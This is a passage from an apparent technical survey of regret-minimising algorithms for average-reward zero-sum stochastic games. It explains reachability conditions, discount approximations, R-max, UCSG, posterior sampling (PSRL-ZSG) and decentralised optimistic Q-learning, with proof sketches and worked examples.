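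When both players learn at the same time, researchers often still assume the stronger kind of condition. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) requires every pair of deterministic Markov policies to connect all the states, to ensure enough exploration. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) assumes that every state stays reachable under every pair of stationary policies. The two-state game violates both assumptions, so neither result covers it.

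### One value for every state

Under the reachability condition, the game has a single value J*, the same from every starting state, and both players have optimal Markov policies μ* and ν*. Wei and colleagues prove this together with the average-reward Bellman equations, which hold for every state s:

J* + h*(s) = max over μ of [r(s, μ, ν*) + Σ P(s′ | s, μ, ν*) h*(s′)]

J* + h*(s) = min over ν of [r(s, μ*, ν) + Σ P(s′ | s, μ*, ν) h*(s′)]

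Here r and P are averaged over the players' random actions, and the sums run over the next state s′. The first equation means that no learner can do better than J* in the long run against ν*. The second means that μ* guarantees J* against everyone. To see this, rearrange it: under μ*, the expected payoff in state s is at least J* + h*(s) minus the expected h* of the next state. Over T steps the intermediate h* terms cancel, and the total expected payoff is at least

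J*·T + h*(first state) − E[h*(last state)] ≥ J*·T − sp(h*)

So a player who knows μ* has an expected regret of at most sp(h*), however long the game lasts and even if the opponent uses the full history. This bound is 1/2 in the two-state game. In the Trap game with random release, J* is 1/2 and the equation for Trap is 1/2 + h*(Trap) = (1/20) h*(Fork) + (19/20) h*(Trap). Therefore h*(Fork) − h*(Trap) = 10, which is the expected regret from one visit to Trap.

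If the opponent can keep the learner in Trap forever, there is no single J*, because the value is 1/2 from Fork and 0 from Trap. Wei and colleagues add that in games without a reachability condition, the players may not have optimal Markov policies.

The proof of the theorem starts with discounted values, which always exist. Suppose the opponent plays its optimal policy for discount factor γ and play is in state s. The learner can travel to any other state s′ in at most D steps on average and play optimally from there. Each step of delay costs at most (1 − γ)V*_γ(s′), which is at most 1 because V*_γ never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

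V*_γ(s) ≥ V*_γ(s′) − D

The learner needs a route only against this one policy, so the condition can let μ depend on ν. The bound D on the differences doesn't depend on γ, so the differences stay bounded as γ approaches 1, and (1 − γ)V*_γ lies between 0 and 1. Both therefore converge along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1, the differences to h* and (1 − γ)V*_γ to J*. These limits satisfy the two equations, and sp(h*) ≤ D.

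### How well a discount approximates the long run

Discounted values are easier to learn than average rewards because they are bounded and each round of Shapley's method shrinks the error. A learner can use them in place of the average-reward objective if γ is close enough to 1. Cravic and colleagues measure the error this introduces. With M = 1/(1 − γ), for every state s,

|J* − (1 − γ)V*_γ(s)| ≤ sp(h*)/M ≤ D/M

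To prove the lower bound on V*_γ(s), let the learner play μ* from s₀ = s against any opponent. The second Bellman equation bounds its expected payoff at each step t from below, so its total discounted payoff is at least

J*·M + E[Σ γ^t (h*(s_t) − h*(s_{t+1}))]

In this sum, h*(s₀) appears once. For t ≥ 1, h*(s_t) appears with weights γ^t and −γ^(t−1), which add up to −(1 − γ)γ^(t−1). Over all t ≥ 1, these combined weights total −1, so the sum equals h*(s₀) minus a weighted average of later values of h*. It is therefore at least −sp(h*), which gives V*_γ(s) ≥ J*·M − sp(h*). If the opponent plays ν*, the first Bellman equation gives the upper bound V*_γ(s) ≤ J*·M + sp(h*) in the same way. Dividing both bounds by M completes the proof.

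The two-state game has J* = 0.25, sp(h*) = 0.5 and D = 2. At γ = 0.9 its values are V*(X) = 2.75 and V*(Y) = 2.25, and the scaled values are 0.025 above and below J*:

| γ | M | Scaled value of X | Scaled value of Y | sp(h*)/M | D/M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.2525 | 0.2475 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.25025 | 0.24975 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

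The true error here is half the span bound because, after the first step, play is equally likely to be in X or Y, so the weighted average of h* is exactly halfway between its two values.

Over T steps, the total error is at most DT/M. With D = 2, a million steps and M = 1,000, the bound is 2,000. A larger M reduces it but makes the discounted game slower to learn, so the Q-learning algorithm of Cravic and colleagues has to balance the two. Cutting play into episodes of H steps adds a similar error, of order DT/H.

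Some one-player algorithms avoid this compromise. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) sets M equal to T, so the approximation adds at most the span of V*_γ to the regret over the entire run. This works because the paper's bound on the regret from learning depends on the span of the values and not on M.

Without reachability, the scaled values (1 − γ)V*_γ may not approximate a single number. In the original Trap game, they are 1/2 for Fork and 0 for Trap at every γ. Zamir and colleagues also study a measure that avoids this problem, called γ-regret, which compares the learner's payoff at each step with the scaled value of its current state. γ-regret can be sublinear without any reachability condition, but low γ-regret shows only that the learner is doing well given the state it is in. A learner stuck in Trap is compared with 0,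 so it has no γ-regret even though it earns 0 per step and would have earned 1/2 by staying in Fork.

### Do we need to know the diameter or the span?

The learner may need a number for D, as well as knowing that D is finite. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues doesn't need one, but the Q-learning algorithm of Cravic and colleagues takes an upper bound on D as an input and uses it to set the size of its bonuses. They note that any known bound on the spans of h* and V*_γ would also work. An input that is ten times too large makes the leading term of the regret bound ten times larger, and the proof doesn't cover an input that is too small.

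Replacing the input with an estimate is hard even with one player. Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, proved that the number of samples needed to estimate the span cannot be bounded in terms of only S, A, the span and the desired precision. In their three-state example, one policy earns an average reward of 1/2 per step and another earns R. If R is just below 1/2, the span is 1/2. If R is just above 1/2, the second policy is optimal and the span is R(1 + p)/p, where p is the small probability of leaving a bad state at each step. With p = 0.01, the span jumps from 0.5 at R = 0.49 to about 51.5 at R = 0.51. The closer R is to 1/2, the more samples it takes to tell the two cases apart.

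The diameter D is easier to estimate. Tuynman and colleagues describe a procedure that estimates it to within a factor of 4. With a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action, the procedure needs about D² samples per state-action pair, ignoring the dependence on S. Without a simulator, the learner has to reach states by acting in the MDP, and it needs about D³SA steps.

Neither procedure is safe against a live opponent, because the diameter depends on the opponent policy that is worst for the learner, and the learner sees only the actions the opponent plays. In the original Trap game, an opponent could release the learner immediately on every visit for 10,000 steps, giving an estimated diameter of 1, and then hold the learner in Trap forever on the next visit.

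Zamir and colleagues worked out how much a one-player learner loses by not knowing the span. They compare two MDPs in which the learner starts in state 1. Staying there gives a payoff of 1/2, while trying to leave gives 0 and moves the learner to state 2 with probability 1/B. Choosing to stay in state 2 gives a payoff of 1. In the first MDP, the learner then remains in state 2, so the best average payoff is 1 and the span is B. In the second, it returns to state 1, so the best average payoff and the span are both 1/2.

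A learner that doesn't know the span has to reach state 2 to find out which MDP it is in. With B = 1,000, this takes about 1,000 attempts, and the learner loses about 500 in total if it is in the second MDP. If it never checks, it loses 1/2 per step in the first MDP. A learner told that the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the first MDP and skip the search.

The leading term of the regret is of order √(sp(h*)·SAT) whether or not the learner knows the span, but knowing it shortens the time before this term dominates. With a span of 10, 10 states and 2 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues reaches the optimal rate after about 20,000 steps if the span is known and 200,000 if it isn't. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithm to reach this rate without prior knowledge, but in the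 same example it is guaranteed to do so only after about 10^56 steps.

With a simulator, the disadvantage largely disappears. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) obtained the best span-based rate without knowing the span. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found a near-optimal policy without knowing D, using on the order of SAD/ε² samples, up to a factor of log(SA), where ε is the allowed loss per step. But a simulator also removes the problem of recovery, since the program can sample any state without traveling there, which a learner facing a live opponent can't do.

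### How a trap shows up in a run

If the designer can't check the condition in advance, the record of a run may reveal a violation. The learner stops visiting some states, and its average payoff settles below J*. Neither sign is enough alone, as these runs of 1,000 steps show:

| Game and play | Visits | Average payoff | J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state game, both players flip fair coins | About 500 to each state | About 0.25 | 0.25 |
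| Two-state game, both always show heads | 1,000 to X, none to Y | 1 | 0.25 |
| Trap with random release, one visit | About 20 to Trap, the rest to Fork | About 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Trap with an opponent who always holds | 1 to Fork, 999 to Trap | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

In the second run, the learner stops visiting Y because the opponent is playing badly, and the learner earns four times the value of the game. Both signs appear only in the last run, where the learner's regret grows by 1/2 at every step.

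The learner usually doesn't know J*, so it helps to repeat the run with different random seeds. In the original Trap game, about half of the runs earn 1/2 per step and the other half earn almost nothing. The mean over all runs, about 0.25, looks like slow learning, but no single run earns close to that.

A long delay can look the same as a permanent trap. If the learner leaves Trap with probability 1/100,000 at each step, the reachability condition holds with D = 100,000, but the learner has only about a 1% chance of getting out within 1,000 steps. Zamir and colleagues show that for any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter at most D in which the expected regret is at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32. With two states, two actions and D = 100,000, this bound covers the first 12,500 steps. In practice, D has to be small compared with the length of the run.

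A good early average doesn't prove safety either. For any number N, Tuynman and colleagues construct an MDP in which a policy that is clearly worse in the long run earns more than the best policy for at least the first N steps.

If a game fails the check, the learner needs outside help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which is dangerous when some errors are permanent. Their learner can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer in similar states. In MDPs with irreversible transitions, both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than T. In the Trap game, one question at the first step would be enough to avoid the loss of T/4. Their guarantee is for a single agent, so it doesn't cover an opponent who adapts to the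 learner.

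## Learning with a model: optimism and posterior sampling

The hard part of learning with a model is deciding how to treat combinations of state and actions that the learner has rarely or never seen. The algorithms in this section all assume the learner sees the opponent's actions.

### R-max: treating the unknown as excellent

In E³, a one-player algorithm that Kearns and Singh published in 1998, the learner decides at each point whether to explore or to use what it already knows. In a two-player game it can't make that decision alone, because it sees a new pair of actions only if the opponent plays the other action in the pair. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed the need for the decision.

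R-max treats every combination (s, a, b) as unknown until the learner has observed it a set number of times. In the learner's model, an unknown combination leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. For known combinations, the model uses the observed payoffs and transition frequencies. The learner computes the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff in this model over the next T_ε steps, plays it, then recomputes. T_ε is the mixing time, the number of steps an optimal policy needs before its average payoff is within ε of its long-run value, whatever the opponent does.

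Suppose that in the two-state game the opponent has shown only heads, so the learner knows only the combinations in which the opponent shows heads. In the learner's model, showing heads earns 1 at every step against heads, and it earns 1 forever against tails, a combination that is still unknown. The learner therefore shows heads. If the opponent keeps showing heads, the learner earns 1 per step, four times J*. If the opponent switches to tails, the learner loses that round but gets data on a new combination.

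Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this holds in general. With payoffs between 0 and 1, over any T_ε steps either the learner's expected average payoff is within α of the best policy's, or the learner reaches an unknown combination with probability at least α. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which will happen. If the opponent avoids unknown combinations, play stays in the part of the game that the model describes correctly, where the learner gets at least the payoff it computed.

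The number of combinations is finite, so the learner can be surprised only a limited number of times, but that limit is very large. A combination counts as known after about (4·S·T_ε/ε)³ observations. In the two-state game with ε = 0.1, T_ε is 3 steps, so each of the eight combinations needs 240³, or 13.8 million, observations. With ε = 0.01, T_ε is 26 and each combination needs about 9 trillion.

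### UCSG: the most favourable plausible game

Under R-max, the learner ignores everything it has seen of a combination's transitions until the count reaches the threshold. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues, called UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game), instead lets the optimism shrink gradually as data come in. It works in phases, and each phase has four steps:

1. For every combination (s, a, b), divide the number of times each next state followed by the number of visits. This gives the estimated transition probabilities.
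2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. Its width shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits.
3. Among all games whose transition probabilities lie in these sets, find one with the highest value, to within 1/√t at time t, and compute the learner's maximin policy for it. A maximin policy is one that guarantees the most against a worst-case opponent.
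4. Play this policy until the number of visits to some combination has doubled since the phase began.

The sets cover only the transitions. Wei and colleagues assume that payoffs are deterministic, so one visit is enough to learn a payoff. They describe the extension to random payoffs as straightforward.

For step 3, UCSG uses an extended game in which the learner picks both an action and transition probabilities from the confidence sets, while the opponent still picks b to lower the learner's reward. A version of Shapley's method then finds the value and policy of this game.

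Consider a run of a million steps in the two-state game, with an allowed failure probability of 0.05. Suppose the learner has seen each combination 100 times and its frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities. The true chance of returning from Y to X is 0.5, but the confidence sets allow anything from 0.26 to 0.74. They also allow a chance of up to 0.24 of staying in X after a mismatch, although the true chance is 0. The most favourable game has both probabilities at their upper ends, and its value is 0.33 instead of the true 0.25. After 10,000 visits to each combination, the value of the most favourable game falls to 0.256. The overestimate does no harm here because the best policy is to flip a fair coin in both the true game and the most favourable one. In a game with a promising route that the learner has seldom tried, the overestimate makes the learner try that route.

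With high probability, the confidence sets contain the true game in every phase, so the value the learner computes is at least J*, up to the planning error. Its policy would earn that value against any opponent in the favourable game. If the learner earns less than J* over a long stretch, the real transitions must differ from those of the favourable game, and the data it collects then narrow the sets.

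Wei and colleagues write A for the number of joint actions, which is AB here. With high probability, UCSG's regret is

Õ((D·S²·AB·T²)^(1/3))

under the reachability condition, and

Õ(D³S⁵AB + DS√(AB·T))

under the stronger condition, in which every pair of Markov policies connects all the states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound is about 32,000 for a million steps of the two-state game, or 13% of J*·T. The second doesn't apply to that game.

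The second bound's better rate can take a very long time to matter. With ten states, D = 10 and two actions per player, the term D³S⁵AB alone is 400 million, and the second bound is smaller than the first only after about 170 billion steps.

Both are still a large improvement on R-max. Wei and colleagues take T_ε to be roughly D/ε, in which case R-max needs D³S²AB/ε⁶ steps to get within ε of J*, and UCSG needs DS²AB/ε³. For the two-state game with ε = 0.1, these are 128 million and 32,000 steps. With ε set according to the length of the run, R-max would have regret of order T^(5/6).

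### Why a changing opponent complicates the proof

UCSG extends UCRL2, a single-player algorithm whose regret is of order DS√(AT). In the single-player proof, an error in the estimated transitions adds to the regret at most the size of that error multiplied by the span of the bias function under the learner's policy, because the span measures how much the next state matters.

That span is at most D, because otherwise a learner in a bad state would do better to travel to a good one first. This also holds in a game if the opponent plays a best response to the learner. But the opponent may play differently, and then the span can be very large.

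For example, suppose a game has two states, Left and Right, and in each the learner chooses whether to stay or switch. Switching always works, so D = 1. The reward in Left is 1/2, and in Right the opponent chooses whether it is 1/2 or 1. An optimal opponent always chooses 1/2, so the value J* is 1/2 and every policy of the learner is a maximin policy. Suppose the learner picks one that stays in Right and leaves Left with probability 1/1,000 per step. Against an opponent who always chooses 1, the learner earns about 500 less in total if it starts in Left instead of Right, because it loses 1/2 per step for about 1,000 steps. The learner has no regret in this game, since it never earns less than J*. But in the proof, an error of 0.01 in a transition estimate can now count for 5 instead of 0.01.

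The opponent may also change its behaviour at every step, so play doesn't settle into the long-run pattern that the one-player proof relies on. Under the stronger condition, Wei and colleagues solve this by analysing an imaginary opponent that plays a single Markov policy. They construct this policy after a phase ends by averaging the action probabilities the real opponent used in each state, and it would have led to roughly the same visits. Travel times under this policy are at most D, and the span is at most 2D once the estimates are accurate enough. The steps before that point contribute the large term D³S⁵AB.

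The reachability condition doesn't limit travel times for arbitrary pairs of policies, so Wei and colleagues divide the run into blocks of H steps, for the proof only. Within a block, the values of two states can differ by at most H, which replaces the missing limit on the span. Treating the endless game as a series of blocks adds an error of DT/H, and the estimation errors add about S√(H·AB·T). As H grows, the first error falls and the second rises. They are equal at H = (D²T/(S²AB))^(1/3), which gives the exponent 2/3. In a million steps of the two-state game, H is 63 and both errors are about 32,000.

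### PSRL-ZSG: drawing a game from the posterior

PSRL-ZSG (Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Stochastic Games), an algorithm by Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, avoids the blocks and the search for the most favourable game. The learner knows the payoffs and starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible transition probabilities. After every step it updates this distribution by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. At the start of each phase, it draws a game from the posterior, computes its maximin policy for that game, and follows that policy until the phase ends.

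Early on, the posterior is wide, so the learner sometimes draws a game in which a rarely tried route looks good and takes that route. As data accumulate, the draws concentrate around the true game.

A phase ends when the visits to some combination have more than doubled, as in UCSG, or when the phase is already one step longer than the previous one. The second rule is used in the proof. Given the history, the true game and the drawn game have the same distribution, so their values are equal on average. This equality would help little if the length of a phase depended heavily on which game the learner drew. The second rule caps each phase's length in advance, so this dependence adds at most 1 to the regret per phase.

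The rest of the proof uses the Bellman equation of the drawn game. Under the learner's policy, the payoff at each step plus the expected change in the bias function is at least the drawn game's value, whatever the opponent does at that step. The proof therefore uses only the drawn game's bias function, not the one under the opponent's real behaviour, which caused the trouble in the Left and Right example. The prior allows only games whose bias function has a span of at most a known number, sp (H in the paper). Regret then comes from changes of policy, which each add at most sp, and from errors in the drawn transition probabilities, which each add at most sp times the error.

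The resulting bound is Õ(sp·S√(AB·T)) under the reachability condition. It improves on UCSG's bound because the span never exceeds D. In the two-state game, sp is 1/2 and D is 2. The gap can be much larger, and *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) points out that some one-player problems have a finite span and an infinite diameter.

The constants, however, are large. For a million steps of the two-state game with sp = 1/2, the full bound given by Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues is more than 260,000, while a learner that earned nothing would have a regret of only 250,000. The bound is about 3 million, or 12% of J*·T, after 100 million steps, and a little over 1% of J*·T after 10 billion.

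The dependence on T is the best possible, because the one-player lower bound of Ω(√(DSAT)) also applies to games. For one player, Zamir and colleagues reach √(sp·SAT). PSRL-ZSG's bound is larger by a factor of √(sp·S) even if the opponent has only one action, which is a factor of 10 with ten states and a span of 10. The lower bound comes from one-player problems, which have no opponent's actions, so it also leaves open whether regret has to grow with B.

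### What Bayesian regret averages over

UCSG's bound is a worst-case guarantee, since it holds with high probability in every game that satisfies the condition. PSRL-ZSG's bound is instead on Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret when the true game is drawn from the learner's prior.

Bayesian regret is an average over games, so it can be small even if the learner does badly in one of them. Suppose the prior gives the two-state game a probability of 1%. If the learner earned nothing in that game for a million steps, its regret would be 250,000, but this would add only 2,500 to the Bayesian regret. If the prior gives the true game a probability of zero, the bound doesn't cover it. Nash-value regret can also be negative, so large gains against a weak opponent in some games can offset losses in others.

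The definition also restricts the opponent. Bayesian regret takes the worst case over strategies that depend only on the history of play, and each strategy is fixed before averaging over games. This excludes an opponent who knows the true game, because its strategy would differ from game to game. Such an opponent's actions would also carry information about the game, which the learner's update by Bayes' rule ignores. The learner's posterior would then be wrong, breaking the proof's requirement that the true game and the drawn game have the same distribution. UCSG's guarantee holds for each game separately, even against an opponent who knows everything about the game.

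The same restriction applies to the episodic version in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*. Player 1's expected regret is at most 37HS√(ABHK·log(SABHK)) against any rule player 2 uses to turn the history into a policy. The payoffs may be unknown and random, and the game needs no reachability condition because play restarts each episode. The paper also cites an earlier optimistic algorithm whose regret is of order √K with high probability, so a learner in an episodic game can achieve the square-root rate without averaging over a prior. The Bayesian version improves the dependence on episode length from H² to H^1.5 and does not need to search for an optimistic game.

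The paper tested the method in a pursuit game on a 3×3 grid that wraps around at the edges, with ten steps per episode. Each player picks a direction, goes that way with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips, and player 1's payoff grows with its distance from player 2. Player 1 always used posterior sampling, and over 50 runs its regret depended on the opponent:

- It was highest when player 2 knew the true game and played the equilibrium, which is exactly the opponent the theorem leaves out.
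- It stayed close to zero when player 2 also used posterior sampling.
- It was lowest when player 2 used fictitious play, a best response to the opponent's past action frequencies in an estimated game.

Player 1's regret still grew more slowly than the number of episodes in these runs. That is reassuring about opponents who know the game, but the evidence comes from one small game. The theorem can't explain the result, because with 81 states and four actions each, its bound falls below the trivial limit of 10 per episode only after about 50 billion episodes.

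### Is the square-root rate possible in the worst case?

No one seems to have published a worst-case √T bound for average-reward games under the reachability condition. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (March 2026) cites only UCSG and PSRL-ZSG for this setting. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues still named only UCSG for average-reward games with visible actions.

Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues suggest that their analysis could help with optimistic algorithms, and there is a fairly short argument that it would. If the true game lies in the confidence sets, a learner who may choose the transition probabilities can choose the true ones, and so can get from any state to any other in at most D expected steps. The favourable game's bias function therefore has a span of at most D. The learner's policy satisfies the Bellman inequality of the favourable game against every action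 of the opponent, just as in the posterior-sampling proof. Each estimation error then adds at most D times its size to the regret, and summing these terms gives a bound of Õ(DS√(AB·T)) for UCSG without any change to the algorithm.

This is only a sketch. A full proof, which none of these papers contains, would also have to handle the planning error in step 3. But the sketch suggests that the exponent 2/3 comes from how Wei and colleagues proved their bound, and that optimistic learners may already do better.

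### What the learner stores and recomputes

Both methods keep a count for each combination of state, learner's action, opponent's action and next state, or S²AB counts in total. PSRL-ZSG can update its posterior from these counts alone if the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is the standard choice for unknown probabilities and was used in the grid experiment. However, this prior gives some weight to games with a very large span, which the bound for PSRL-ZSG excludes. A learner could discard these games and draw again, but it would have to solve each drawn game to find its span.

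| | UCSG | PSRL-ZSG |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Length of the run, allowed failure probability | Payoffs, a prior, a limit on the span |
| Work at the start of a phase | Update the confidence sets, find the most favourable game and its maximin policy | Draw a game, find its maximin policy |
| Phases in a million steps of the two-state game | At most about 160 | At most about 18,000 |

Planning takes most of the computation. Each round of Shapley's method usually requires solving one linear program per state, and an average-reward game needs many rounds. UCSG also has to find the most favourable transition probabilities for every combination of state and actions in every round, which is why *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* describes optimistic methods as more computationally demanding. But UCSG plans far less often, because a phase ends only when a visit count doubles.

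For a game with 1,000 states and ten actions per player, the learner stores 100 million counts. In each round of planning it solves 1,000 linear programs, and UCSG also runs 100,000 searches for favourable probabilities, each over up to 1,000 next states.

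## Learning without a model when the opponent's actions are visible

Cravic and colleagues designed decentralised optimistic Nash Q-learning (DONQ-learning), an algorithm for average-reward games that needs no transition counts or planning. It was the first model-free algorithm with a regret guarantee in this setting. Like UCSG, it requires the opponent's actions to be visible and the reachability condition to hold.

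Its expected regret is of order T^(2/3). The high-probability bound is weaker, of order T^(3/4), because the learner's estimates can stay far too high when the opponent plays badly.

### The algorithms it combines

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target, the payoff received plus the estimated value of the next state. The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities, because likely next states appear in the targets more often.

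Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues turned this into an algorithm with a regret guarantee for episodic one-player problems. Besides using the optimistic starting values and the bonus, they changed the learning rate, which is the fraction of the way each update moves the estimate toward its target. Their simplest version has regret Õ(√(H⁴SAT)). A version whose bonus depends on the observed variance of the next state's value has regret Õ(√(H³SAT)), which is within a factor of √H of the lower bound.

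Their proof works backwards from the end of an episode, so it doesn't apply to a game that never ends. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, adapted the method to discounted problems, where the discount takes the place of the episode's end. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, then extended it to the average-reward objective. Without a discount, Q-value estimates can grow without limit, and there is no maximum total reward that an optimistic learner could use as its starting estimate. Wei and colleagues therefore gave the learner an artificial discount factor, set closer to 1 for longer runs. With high probability, the regret is Õ(sp(h*)·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)).

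Bai and colleagues developed Optimistic Nash Q-learning for episodic games. The method controls both players, so it needs one table that overestimates one player's values and another that underestimates them, and it computes a joint distribution over both players' actions from the two tables. Tian and colleagues adapted it to a learner who controls only one player. DONQ-learning takes its artificial discount from the average-reward work and its one-sided matrix game from this work on games.

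### One step of the algorithm

The learner needs four numbers in advance: the length of the run T, an allowed failure probability δ, an upper bound on the diameter (also written D here), and the effective horizon M, which sets the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/M. It starts with a uniform policy in every state and sets every Q-value and state value to M, the highest possible discounted total. It then repeats five steps:

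1. In the current state s, draw an action a from the policy for s. Observe the opponent's action b, the payoff r and the next state s′.
2. Add 1 to the count of visits to (s, a, b), and call the new count τ.
3. Update the estimate for this combination:

   Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a, b) + α·[r + γ·V̂(s′) + β]

   with learning rate α = (M + 1)/(M + τ) and bonus β = 2D√(M·log(2T/δ)/τ).
4. Lower Q̂(s, a, b) to the new Q(s, a, b) if that is smaller. Otherwise leave it alone.
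5. Solve the matrix game whose entries are Q̂(s, ·, ·). Its maximin policy becomes the learner's policy in s, and its value becomes V̂(s).

Nothing changes in any other state, so the learner solves one A × B matrix game per step.

The learning rate (M + 1)/(M + τ) favors recent targets, because early targets contain early values of V̂, which are far too high. With M = 10 and 1,000 visits, the first 500 targets get about 0.05% of the total weight. They would get half under the rate 1/τ, which makes the estimate a plain average of all targets. Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues found it essential to favor recent targets, since analyses of the plain average give regret that grows exponentially with the horizon.

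The bonus offsets the error that unlucky next states cause in the weighted average of the targets. The true discounted values V* of two states differ by at most D, which limits how far these next states can pull the average below the true Q-value. With high probability this error is at most 2D√(M·log(2T/δ)/τ), which equals the bonus. The weighted average of all past bonuses is between one and two times the current bonus, so it covers the error and keeps the estimate above the true Q-value.

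Step 4 never increases Q̂. The raw estimate Q can be far above M early on, when the bonus is large, but Q̂ starts at M and so never exceeds it. The proof also uses the fact that Q̂ never rises, because this means it can fall by at most M in total.

Step 5 produces a second policy, for the minimising player in the estimated matrix game. The learner uses it only to compute V̂(s). The real opponent's policy remains unknown and may be completely different.

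In the two-state game with M = 10, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the first bonus is about 53. If the first visit to X produces a mismatch, the learning rate is 1, so the raw estimate becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 53 = 62 and Q̂ stays at 10. No estimate can fall below 10 until the bonus for some combination drops below 1, which takes 2,801 visits. Even then, V̂(X) falls only after the learner has seen both kinds of mismatch that often, because until then one side of the coin still appears to guarantee 10. If both players flip fair coins for all million steps, each combination gets about 125,000 visits, and a rough calculation puts V̂(X) at a little over 5, compared with a true value of 2.75. The learner still does well, because all the estimates in X are too high by about the same amount, so a fair coin is still the best policy for them.

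### Four sources of regret

The proof splits the regret at each step into four parts. Let Q* and V* be the true values of the discounted game, and let Eₜ[·] be the average over the actions that both players might have drawn at step t from the policies they were using. The last part needs a symbol of its own:

ζₜ = Eₜ[Q̂ − Q*] − (Q̂ − Q*)(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)

This is the average overestimate in the current state minus the overestimate for the actions actually played. The regret at step t, J* − rₜ, is the sum of the four entries in the middle column:

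| Source | Part of the regret at step t | Bound on the total over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | J* − (1 − γ)V*(sₜ) | DT/M |
| Overestimation | V*(sₜ) − Eₜ[Q*] − ζₜ | 12D√(SABM·T·log(2T/δ)) + c·SABM |
| Chance in payoffs and next states | Eₜ[Q*] − rₜ − γV*(sₜ) | c′·D√(T·log(4/δ)) |
| Uneven overestimates | ζₜ | 2M√(2T·log(2/δ)), or 0 in expectation |

Here c and c′ are constants that don't depend on the game. The discounting bound is the approximation error derived earlier, D/M per step.

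The chance part is small because the Bellman equation gives Q*(s, a, b) as the payoff plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This leaves two terms. The first is the random variation in the players' actions and the next states, which is of order D√T. The second is the sum of the differences γ(V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)), which contributes at most D because all but the first and last values cancel.

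The overestimation bound takes the most work to prove. V̂(sₜ) is at least V*(sₜ), because the estimates are optimistic. V̂(sₜ) is also at most Eₜ[Q̂], because it is the learner's value against the worst-case opponent in the estimated matrix game, and the actual opponent can't hold the learner below that. So V*(sₜ) − Eₜ[Q*], the amount by which the learner falls short of the discounted value, is at most Eₜ[Q̂ − Q*], which equals the overestimate for the combination of actions actually played plus ζₜ. The proof handles ζₜ separately because only the combination played receives an update, so only its overestimate is sure to shrink.

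After τ visits, this overestimate has two components. One is at most 6D√(M·log(2T/δ)/τ), where randomness in the next states contributes 2 of the factor of 6 and the accumulated bonuses contribute up to 4. For a combination visited n times, the 1/√τ terms sum to at most 2√n. The total over all combinations is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives 2√(SABT). Multiplying this by 6D√(M·log(2T/δ)) gives the leading term in the table.

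The other component consists of errors inherited from V̂ at the next states. The learning rate keeps these errors from compounding. Each target influences all later estimates of its combination, and under the rate (M + 1)/(M + τ) its weights in those estimates add up to at most 1 + 1/M. Each inherited error is also multiplied by γ = 1 − 1/M, and the product of the two factors is 1 − 1/M², just under 1. The inherited errors therefore total no more than V̂'s overestimates of V* along the run, apart from a term of order SM. Those overestimates appear with a minus sign in the split V* − Eₜ[Q*] = (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − Eₜ[Q*]), so the two sums cancel. With a plain average, the weights of the first of 1,000 targets would add up to about 7.5, and the sums would not cancel.

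The uneven part, the sum of ζₜ, doesn't arise with one player. The learner of Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues always takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is nothing to average over and their proof has only the other three parts. In a game, both players randomise. Suppose the estimates in some state are 8 too high when the opponent shows heads and 2 too high when it shows tails, and the opponent flips a fair coin. The average overestimate is 5, so ζₜ is −3 or +3. It averages zero because the players draw their actions from the same policies that define Eₜ. Over a single run, however, the sum of these errors behaves like a random walk, and the proof bounds each step only by 2M.

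### Two ways to set M

The choice of M has to balance these parts. Up to factors that don't involve M or T, the discounting part is T/M, the overestimation part is √(MT), and the uneven part is M√T.

The uneven part averages out in the expected regret. The learner sets δ = 1/T, so the rare runs in which the confidence bounds fail add only a constant to the expectation. The remaining two parts are equal when T/M = √(MT), or M = T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3).

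If the guarantee has to hold for a single run with high probability, the uneven part comes back. It is always larger than √(MT), so the balance is now T/M = M√T. This gives M = T^(1/4) and regret of order T^(3/4). For a trillion steps, the parts are:

| M | T/M | √(MT) | M√T |
|---|---|---|---|
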